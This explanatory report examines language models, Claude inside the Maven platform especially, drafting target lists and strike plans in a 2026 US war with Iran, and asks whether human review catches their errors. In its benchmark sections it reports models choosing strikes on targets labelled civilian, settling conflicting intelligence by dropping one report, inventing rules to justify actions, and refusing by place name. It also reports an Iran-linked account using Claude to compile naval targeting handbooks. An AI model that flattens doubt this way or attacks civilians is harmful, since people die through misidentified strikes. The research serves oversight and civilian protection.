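A useful record would include the original estimate, the age of the population data, the time of the last check, and a later count by people who had spoken to survivors.

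## Target lists and strike plans written by language models

A commander usually receives a casualty estimate as one figure in a longer document that also covers the target, the unit, the weapon and the timing. A language model, which is software that learns from large amounts of text to summarise, answer questions and write, can now draft much of that document. In late 2024 the US military added one, Anthropic's Claude, to Maven. Maven's image recognition labels objects in pictures, and Claude can work on the reports, records and lists that people and other programs produce. Claude can therefore introduce mistakes at any stage from the first summary to the strike plan.

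### What the model does in a targeting platform

CSIS, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, describes three tools in Maven that use language models. One lets staff upload documents and ask questions about them, another provides AI assistants that can access an organisation's own data, and the third lets people build functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of image detections and find patterns in them over time. He said they also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, which are plans that combine a target, a unit, a weapon, a time and a route.

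According to Klare, commanders can ask the combined system to list one kind of target, such as missile batteries or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance. Matching a target to a unit may not need a language model. CSIS describes a recommendation algorithm that uses ordinary calculations to compare the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The language model probably contributes more by explaining the options and letting staff revise a plan in plain English.

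An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, work that once took 50 hours takes one, but these figures don't measure accuracy.

### What officials and unnamed sources say about Claude

Officials have said little on the record about Claude's part in the Iran war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that "advanced AI tools" help his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds. In the remarks that Klare quotes, neither Cooper nor Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, named Claude. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* confirmed through two unnamed sources that the military was using Claude and noted that the Pentagon had not explained exactly how.

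The more specific claims come from the press. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report in which three people familiar with Maven said the system, which had Claude embedded in it, was helping to find and prioritise targets in real time. According to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, two of the Post's sources said the system had suggested hundreds of targets during planning, with coordinates and a ranking. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which listed "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" as uses of Claude.

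The Decoder reported that the software suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it probably merged two numbers from the Post's report. The Post reported hundreds of suggestions and 1,000 targets struck by American forces. If the software had suggested 1,000 targets, it might have proposed nearly everything the military hit.

"Suggested" is also ambiguous. Claude may have helped find sites that nobody had considered, or it may only have sorted a list that Central Command already had.

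The most detailed public description of Claude compiling targeting material concerns its use by an adversary of the United States. In September, Anthropic said an Iran-linked account had used Claude to write "targeting handbooks" on the US Navy, according to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). The material included ship transponder identifiers and the names of American personnel, taken from captions on public photographs. Anthropic didn't know whether Iran had used any of it in an operation.

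### How an analyst's doubt disappears

Here is an invented example of how a note can pass through such a system.

| Stage | Text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note | "Probably a rocket workshop as of 3 May, according to one source. Washing on the roof since 20 May. Families may have moved in." | Nothing |
| Summary of 40 reports | "Site 14 is a rocket workshop with possible civilian presence." | The dates, the single source and the word "probably" |
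| Ranked list | "14. Rocket workshop. Priority: high." | The civilians |
| Course of action | "Two aircraft attack sites 11 to 16 from the north at 04:00." | Any description of the site |

The summary does the most damage. It turns "probably" into "is", and it also obscures what the washing might mean. The washing appeared after the source's report, so the workshop may have closed and become a home, but "possible civilian presence" suggests bystanders at a military site. This replaces the analyst's doubt about whether the building was a lawful target with a question about how many civilians an attack would kill.

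Staff officers also drop caveats when they shorten reports, but software can shorten thousands of reports in the time an officer needs for a few. A reader cannot tell from a confident sentence whether it is based on one source or ten.

Ranking targets by importance can hide uncertainty, even if the summary of the evidence described it carefully. Suppose planners give a suspected commander's house an importance of 10 and a suspected radar station a 7. Based on the evidence, there is a 50% chance that the house is the commander's and a 95% chance that the radar station is real. Ranking by importance alone puts the house first. Multiplying importance by probability gives 5 for the house and 6.65 for the radar station, which puts the radar station first. But the house would still be second on a list of places to bomb, despite a 50% chance that it isn't the commander's. It should go back to an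 analyst before anyone ranks it.

The last step combines several targets in one plan. If each of the six sites in the example has an 85% chance of matching its description, and the errors are independent, the chance that all six match is only 38%. A commander who doubts site 14 can remove it, but that may mean reworking the aircraft, fuel and timing for the other five, so it is easier to approve the whole plan.

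Asking for more plans doesn't help much either, because three plans that differ in route, weapon and hour can all attack site 14, and choosing the best of them doesn't check what the building is. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks for a user, could give commanders new options and reduce groupthink. Such agents might well find a better route or a smaller bomb.

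A language model could also preserve caveats better than a tired officer does. Designers could require every row in a list to show the date of the latest evidence, the number of independent sources and any open question about civilian status. They could also keep a site out of the ranking until somebody had answered that question. To test this, the Pentagon could feed in 1,000 notes with known caveats and count how many caveats remain after each step. If each of the three steps in the example kept 80% of the caveats it received, only about half would reach the commander.

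### Tests with missing and conflicting intelligence

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the evidence is poor. It gave nine models 136 anonymised scenarios from conflicts since 1945 and asked each to act as a commander and draft a course of action. Military lawyers wrote the marking checklists, and three language models applied them.

The researchers then deleted some of the sentences in each scenario, or replaced facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, scored 0.84 out of 1 for the quality of its decisions. It scored 0.74 with 40% of the sentences missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Conflicting reports lowered its score more, to 0.48 when they made up 40% of the information.

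The models' behaviour is more relevant here than their scores. When a lot of information was missing, they didn't reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification. If a scenario still gave troop numbers but no longer mentioned terrain or nearby civilians, they often decided by comparing the numbers alone. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. A model that did this in a summary would present a disputed claim as settled.

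The falling scores alone don't prove the models were overconfident. The scores depend on choosing the right targets, forces and timing, and on protecting one's own troops, so a model that sensibly asked for more intelligence could have scored badly. Human planners would also do worse with 60% of the sentences missing, and the study doesn't compare the models with people. The evidence about caution comes from the researchers' reading of the answers, not from a count.

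*WARBENCH* also measured how often the models' recommendations followed the law of war in the scenarios that tested this. The table shows the results for five of the nine models.

| Model | Complied with the law | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

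The gap between the large models and the smallest is too wide to dismiss, but the gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 is not a good basis for choosing a supplier. Even the best automated judges disagreed with human experts in two of 27 trial cases, and both models were among the judges.

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27%. Models that identified more of the relevant legal constraints also complied more often, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to identify the rule. Asking models to write out their reasoning first raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The researchers suggest telling a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything, which takes little effort and is probably worth doing.

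The models reacted to the subject of a scenario, so their refusals were a poor guide to weak evidence. The three commercial models, Claude, GPT and Gemini, all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused one set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has described a different worry, that a refusal during an operation could put American troops at risk, according to Fortune (2026). If a model refuses because of a place name, a commander has good reason to want refusals removed. But it would be useful for a model to decline to nominate a building because its two sources disagreed, and an order to remove every refusal could remove that one too.

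Two other benchmarks test parts of the same problem. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) found that models are better at identifying facts in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, than at resolving ambiguity or judging proportionality under uncertainty. Some also invented rules when asked to justify an action. The paper recommends a separate program to check the output, flag uncertainty and send difficult cases to a person. *MA-Bench* (2026) scores military plans against criteria from American planning doctrine, with special weight on critical omissions. A similar test for target summaries could fail a model for leaving out the washing on the roof, even if every sentence it wrote was true.

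### Simulated wars and civilian targets

Earlier experiments mostly tested whether language models would start or win wars. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models play eight countries in simulated crises and scored how far they escalated. COA-GPT, another project that year, used a language model to write courses of action quickly. *MA-Bench* reports that COA-GPT's plans were judged by the results of simulated battles rather than by whether they followed doctrine.

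*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the design of Rivera and colleagues to measure strikes on civilians. In each game, one model played all six countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Every turn, each country could take three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the 30 were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Three models played 30 games each, with the conflict set in Eastern Europe, the Middle East or the South China Sea.

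| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

A simulation allows up to 252 actions (6 countries × 14 turns × 3 actions). If the countries had chosen at random, about 42 would have been strikes on civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 chose such strikes about one-twelfth as often as random choice would have, and Gemini-2.5 about one forty-seventh as often. All three models mostly avoided civilian targets, but they sometimes attacked places that the menu clearly labeled as civilian, which is a serious failure in software meant to help with targeting.

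Only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 in the number of civilian strikes is clearly too large to be chance. The region made no clear difference to these counts. As the conflicts went on, the average expected deaths per strike on civilian and dual-use targets combined rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall took the death figures for each type of target from only three historical attacks, so they are useful for comparing models and turns, but not for predicting casualties.

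Drinkall acknowledges that making half the available options strikes may have encouraged aggression. The models also played governments pursuing their own interests, which is a different task from helping an officer check a target. No people played the same game for comparison.

A greater limitation is that the experiment's labels correctly identified civilian targets, such as "civilian hospital." At Minab, the target data described the school as a military site. Drinkall's simulation measures whether a model will choose to attack targets labeled as civilian, but it doesn't test whether the model would detect a wrong label.

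### How far the experiments apply to Maven

None of these studies tested Maven. Two of Drinkall's three models date from 2024, and none is Claude. Li and colleagues tested a version of Claude that was current when the Iran war began, but without Maven's data, instructions or safeguards, which the Pentagon hasn't disclosed. Maven may do better than a model working alone, because staff can compare its output with imagery, original reports and a no-strike list. But it may do worse, because real intelligence contains more contradictions than a written scenario and staff had to process far more than 136 cases.

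Li and colleagues chose scenarios with difficult legal problems, so the error rates they found shouldn't be applied to real target lists. A radar station in the desert poses few of these problems, so Claude's 8% failure rate doesn't mean that 8% of the 13,000 targets in Iran were unlawful.

The tendency to settle on one of two conflicting reports is more likely to carry over. It appeared in all nine models, from the weakest to the strongest, so it probably doesn't depend on one company's training. Newer models may handle conflicting reports better, and Maven's designers may have built a check for them. But a military that relies on summaries should assume the problem exists until its own tests show otherwise.

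### Changing the model

The differences between models began to matter in practice in early 2026. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The military kept using it in the Iran campaign while it waited for a replacement, according to The News International. In March, a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

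SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, would supply Maven. In August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to a general AI portal that already offered Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). That portal is separate from Maven.

Accounts differ on how hard it is to replace the model. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir says that replacing one model with another is simple. The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Maven contains many prompts and workflows built with Claude, and that Palantir will have to rebuild parts of the software. Both may be right, because installing the new model could take an afternoon, but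 an instruction that made Claude mark a doubtful site might have less effect on its successor. The only way to find out is to repeat the tests after each change, with the same instructions and data that staff use in operations.

### The Agent Network

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, plans to give AI agents a larger part in this work. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) described a project called Agent Network that would support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It launched the project on 25 June with Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. According to the department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds".

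The department also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". A commander makes the final choice, but if agents scan reports on 200 sites and present three, they have also made a selection. The commander may never hear of the other 197 sites, or of a report that contradicts one of the three.

Continuous scanning could also protect civilians by finding warnings like the 2019 note on the school at Minab. Whether Agent Network does this depends on which databases it can read and whether its designers have set it to look for reasons not to attack. The announcement contains promises of rigorous testing and less risk of collateral damage, but no test results.

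In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company and edits a publication about agents, says that agents can reduce weeks of analysis to an afternoon. He considers a stupid agent less dangerous than a confident one that has no log of its actions and no person responsible for its decisions. A defence intelligence official outside the programme told the publication that many Pentagon offices were starting to use agents, and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

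In November the Pentagon gave the office in charge of Agent Network a new name, the Super Intelligence Office. It said existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged the office to share more information with the public, as it did under its old name.

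## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

A person still has to approve a strike plan, even if a language model drafted it. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast. He added that AI can do in seconds what used to take hours or even days. Human review, meaning any check by a person between the software's output and the strike, protects civilians only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake and stop the attack. How likely this is depends on what the reviewer sees, how much time there is, whether independent evidence is available and what the consequences of refusing are.

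### How long a review can last

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If ten teams had divided 1,000 targets among themselves and worked around the clock that day, they would have had an average of 14.4 minutes to review each one (10 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000).

| Work for ten teams | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours, all reviewed that day | 14.4 minutes |
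| The same, but 800 files are ready and need only a 5-minute recheck | 52 minutes for each of the other 200 |
| 342 targets a day, the average over 38 days in Iran | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions in one hour | 36 seconds |

Many of the files existed before the war, so the 14.4 minutes isn't an estimate of the time anyone actually spent. Analysts who check a site in peacetime can wait a week for a better picture, but a later five-minute recheck may not reveal what has changed.

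The last row comes from Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, which reports a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Cooper said that some processes now take seconds but gave no number of decisions, so his remarks don't confirm that the military has reached this goal, although the article suggests they do.

Software also reduces the number of people involved. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with 20 people where the older cell had needed more than 2,000 support staff. At 1,000 decisions an hour, 2,000 people could put two hours of work into each decision, and 20 people could put in 72 seconds. Much of the older work was probably moving information between systems, which software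 can do without any loss, but a person who copies a location from one system to another may also notice that it is a school.

Adding teams doesn't give the commander more time. A commander who personally approved 342 targets in a 12-hour day would have about two minutes for each. In practice, commanders approve lists and delegate, so their approval is only as reliable as the earlier checks.

Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Staff could use the saved time to check targets more carefully or to attack more of them. The pace of the Iran campaign suggests that they used much of it to attack more. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) warns that a faster tempo leaves less time for review, and that oversight could become a formality if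 operators defer to the software.

A short review can be useful. An analyst who spends two minutes on a new picture of a building may learn more than one who rereads the old file for an hour. Some Israeli officers described reviews of about 20 seconds, which would not be enough time for either. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that the targeting errors reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

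### How many wrong targets survive

The number of wrong targets that get through review is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

where *N* is the number of targets, *e* is the share that are wrong and *d* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Suppose 5% of 1,000 targets are wrong, which makes 50. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 20 survive. If they catch only 5%, 47 or 48 survive. A catch rate that low is plausible when the reviewer reads the same faulty record as the software. These rates are all assumptions, because no armed force has published its own.

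When reviewers have more targets to check, they have less time for each and may catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose ten teams review 100 targets a day, spending 144 minutes on each, and five of the targets are wrong. If the teams catch 60% of the errors, they approve two wrong targets. If software then raises the number to 1,000 with the same error rate, and the shorter reviews catch only 30% of the errors, the teams approve 35 wrong targets, more than 17 times as many.

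Better software can also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of overreliance with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who finds only one wrong file in every 20 will learn that checking rarely finds anything. If an upgrade halves the error rate from 5% to 2.5% but the catch rate falls from 60% to 10%, 22 or 23 wrong targets in every 1,000 survive review instead of 20. The upgrade still helps if reviewers catch more than 20% of the errors, so the risk is a reason to measure reviewers' vigilance rather than to choose worse software.

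The catch rate also depends on the kind of error. Suppose that 20 of the 50 wrong targets contain an error visible in the file, such as coordinates that don't match the photograph, and one review catches 80% of these. The other 30 come from false database entries, and one review catches 5% of these. In the table, later reviewers use the same records and miss the same false entries.

| Number of reviews | Visible slips left | False entries left | Total |
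|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| One | 4 | 28.5 | 32.5 |
| Three | 0.2 | 28.5 | 28.7 |

The second and third reviews together remove about four more wrong targets. If the military instead followed the first review with one check against a new source, and that check caught half of the remaining wrong targets, about 18 would be left.

### When every reviewer reads the same record

Stanley described Maven to Congress as a "single-pane-of-glass" that everyone from deployed operators to the president can look through. It had more than 50,000 users in May 2026, and hundreds of them could work with the same information at once. An advantage of a shared system is that a correction can reach everyone, whereas at Minab the analyst's note about the school was in a tool with no link to the target database.

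A false entry in a shared record also reaches every reviewer who relies on that record, so extra approvals add little. Suppose again that 5% of targets are wrong and that reviewers never reject a sound one. If three reviewers work from different evidence and each independently catches 60% of the errors, the chance that a target they all approve is wrong falls from 5% to about 0.3%. If all three rely on the same record and together catch only 5% of the errors, it falls to about 4.8%. The file shows three approvals in both cases, so a commander can't tell from the approvals whether the reviewers used different evidence.

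More sources help only if the reviewer can compare them. According to Stanley, Maven's developers have been adding new signals intelligence. A reviewer could notice that an intercepted call from a building contradicts its database entry, but probably won't if the software has already merged the two into the label "naval facility" and the reviewer doesn't open the original call.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that people rarely look for such contradictions. In an interview about the "kill chain" scenario her institute built with Airwars, she said people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendations without corroborating the evidence.

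### How often people give way to software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, acting on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, failing to act because the system gave no alert. People in the experiments below received explicit advice, so the results mainly measure errors of commission and can't be used to estimate errors of omission, such as the reported reliance on Maven to flag stale intelligence about Minab.

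*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest rates of deference. Participants played the operator of an armed drone for 12 rounds. In each round they saw eight aerial pictures in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

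The researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and asked them to take the task seriously. The robot had also told them that it could be wrong.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
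| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people still changed their identifications in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement provided no information. Software that happens to match an analyst's first impression could similarly make the analyst more confident without adding evidence.

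Participants who had first identified civilians were less often persuaded to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less likely to follow bad advice to harm than bad advice to hold back.

The participants' deference to the robot is understandable. Nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, so they had no good way to discover that the advice was random, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is sensible to defer to a more accurate adviser. If a person is right 72% of the time, a program is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the program will be right in about 78% of their disagreements. If the program is right only 60% of the time, the person will be right in about 63% of them. The participants' mistake was to assume that the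 robot was competent. Reviewers of real targets can easily make the same mistake without finding out, since damage assessments often don't establish who died.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. They could change their answer, and did in 23% of the rounds with advice.

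That rate includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with people's first answers. If the adviser disagreed in half of the rounds, and nobody changed an answer that it supported, people changed their answers in about 46% of disagreements. This is still below the rates in the drone experiment, possibly because the aircraft's features stayed in view while the drone operators had to rely on memory.

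People also deferred to human advisers. The researchers described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. People deferred most often to the well-trained human, but among advisers still in testing, they deferred more to the algorithm. An army that replaced its software with human analysts would therefore still have part of this problem, although the analysts would produce far fewer recommendations.

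Horowitz and Kahn also measured people's knowledge of AI and familiarity with it. They estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Their explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and more knowledge teaches them its limits. If so, a short training course could make a reviewer worse. But the evidence on experts is thin, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The study also compared different people rather than following anyone as they learned.

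A reviewer's attitude toward AI can also affect what they miss. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Those with a positive view of AI were more likely to be misled by its guidance.

### Whether military training helps

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the aircraft task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 civilians from the nine-country study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the civilians, whichever of the paper's two sets of rates is used. The summary table gives 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while the main results give 6.5% and 11.6%. Using the higher rates and the same assumptions as before, cadets changed their answers in about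 28% of disagreements, compared with 46% for civilians.

This is the best evidence here that future officers resist bad advice better than the public does, but it is weaker evidence that training is the reason. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians had identified 52%, barely above chance, and people who are good at a task have less reason to take advice. The cadets were also more likely to be men and to study technical subjects, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues say they can't definitively prove that training made the difference.

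The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6%). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behavior as well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it would be, since a tested system should be more reliable. In the experiment, however, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the description that swayed the cadets was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy.

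An operator who hears that a targeting system has passed extensive tests may defer to it even in places where nobody has tested it. Maven's early models lost more than half their accuracy between Afghanistan and the Philippines, yet operators in both countries could truthfully have been told that engineers had tested them.

The cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's uses, but also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by about 7 percentage points. Among civilians, agreement exceeded disagreement by about 27 points. Doubt about AI's accuracy may do more than a general dislike of the technology to keep a reviewer from trusting it too readily, though the study wasn't designed to separate the two.

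### How far the experiments apply to targeting officers

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this identification task differently, but their later study with Samotin found a large difference. The rates of 58% and 67% in the drone experiment are probably too high for trained officers. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and call for studies of military, police and emergency medical staff.

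Cadets aren't experienced targeting officers either. They were about 23 years old on average and took a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit. Fewer than half of the 529 invited completed it. Unlike participants in these experiments, an officer can ask for a new photograph or call another agency, and has to answer for the result. These differences should make officers more careful. But officers may be tired, may work for a commander who wants more targets, and may have used the software for months without noticing an error. Nobody has run the same test on a working targeting cell, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

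In most rounds, the aircraft pictures contained enough information to determine the answer. An aerial photograph of a house often doesn't, because it can't show whether the man inside is a fighter. Even a reviewer with no automation bias will approve a wrong target if everything on the screen supports it. Training officers to be more sceptical could help them catch many more visible errors but barely more false database entries, unless it leads them to check other sources.

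In 2003, according to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the trained crews' established practice was to favour the automated settings. In 1988, the trained crew of the American cruiser Vincennes made the opposite mistake. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

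Psychologists call the second kind of mistake algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. The formula for surviving errors does not include this mistake. If software correctly marks a building as a school and a reviewer overrules it, the reviewer adds a wrong target to the list.

### What it costs to refuse

When there is a queue of targets, a careful check of one takes time away from the others, so a conscientious reviewer can make the rest of the list less safe. Suppose ten teams working around the clock have 240 hours between them each day to review 1,000 targets. If they have doubts about 100 targets and each doubt takes two hours to resolve, those checks use 200 hours and leave less than three minutes for each of the other 900.

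The alternative is to postpone the doubtful targets. If 25 of the 100 are wrong, postponing them all prevents 25 wrongful attacks and delays 75 sound ones. The delay is easy to accept if the 75 are empty barracks, but much harder if they are missile launchers that will fire within the hour. A reviewer who sees only one file at a time may not know which choice the commander would prefer.

Reviewers also face uneven consequences for their mistakes. If an officer rejects a real rocket site and the enemy fires from it the next day, colleagues can trace the decision to the officer, but if the officer mistakenly approves a strike on a family's house, the damage assessment may record a successful strike. Pressure to produce targets quickly, which sources described in both the Israeli and the American campaigns, makes it even harder to reject a target.

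Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. This bias should make it easier to refuse a strike that needs a reviewer's approval, because refusing means doing nothing. But if a list goes ahead unless somebody objects, the same bias makes a reviewer more likely to stay silent and let the attack happen.

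### The September 2026 hearing and the case for trained staff

Five witnesses appeared on 16 September 2026 at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped.

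Two of the witnesses, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, came from organisations that had already taken a position. In June, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) called on companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain" because it increases the speed and scale of attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The other three witnesses were Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston. No serving Pentagon official was on the witness list.

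The witnesses' warning is consistent with the arithmetic, but it is cautious, and "may not be enough" leaves open how often approval fails. Klare reports a similarly cautious comment from Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, who said that approval "could end up just being a mere formality".

Defenders of the current process emphasize the role of human reviewers. Burgos-Herrera, who described one AI targeting tool to Air & Space Forces Magazine, said it gives trained targeting officers better data and leaves the decision to them. Officers can confirm or reject what the software adds, and confirmed information can then be used in checks for civilian harm. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, agreed that humans should remain accountable and thought AI could help militaries improve their record.

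The argument for using software in review is stronger when it looks for civilians than when it looks for targets. If it wrongly reports a clinic near a target, an officer can check the report in a few minutes. If it finds a clinic missing from the target file, it has caught an error that several rounds of human review might not have caught.

Layers of approval also help, because each reviewer brings knowledge that isn't in the target record. A lawyer may notice that nobody has explained why a bank is a military objective. A weapons specialist may see that the bomb is too large for the street, and an analyst who knows the district may see that a building listed as a barracks has a playground. The analyst who recognised the school at Minab shows that trained staff can catch such errors.

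But the layers of review are probably weaker against misidentified targets, because a lawyer or weapons specialist usually takes the identification from the file. A commander who cites many layers of review as the safeguard also can't count replacing 2,000 people with a cell of 20 as a gain, unless somebody has shown that the smaller cell catches as many errors.

Outsiders can't calculate what share of mistaken targets reviewers catch. When reviewers remove a school from a target list, there is no strike for anyone to investigate, so the public sees only some of the mistakes that reviewers miss.

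An armed force could estimate the rate by having two people review the same files separately. Suppose the first finds 20 wrong targets, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 60% of the wrong targets that the first found, so the second's 15 are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 25. Together they found 23 different wrong targets, leaving only about two. This works only if the reviewers don't tend to miss the same errors. If both read the same database, the estimate leaves out false entries that neither could have recognised, and there could be 50 wrong targets while the calculation still gives 25.

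## What the law of war requires when civilian status is in doubt

A reviewer who has no doubts about a target will usually approve it, and a false database entry gives little cause for doubt. The law of war has rules for attackers who are unsure about a target and for those who haven't checked it carefully enough to find reasons for doubt. The most detailed version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Those three are still bound by any of the protocol's rules that are also customary law, which binds every state and consists of rules that states generally follow and regard as obligatory.

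### The protocol's rules on attack

The protocol defines a military objective as something that effectively contributes to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A building must meet this definition at the time of the attack, so past use as a barracks doesn't make it a target. The Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Education under attack during conflict* (2026) adds that schools are presumed to be civilian, and that pupils and staff lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

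| Article | What an attacker must do | Standing outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | Widely accepted, but states disagree about how much doubt is enough |
| 52(3) | Presume, in case of doubt, that a normally civilian object such as a school or home is not in military use | The United States long rejected it and has accepted a version since 2023 |
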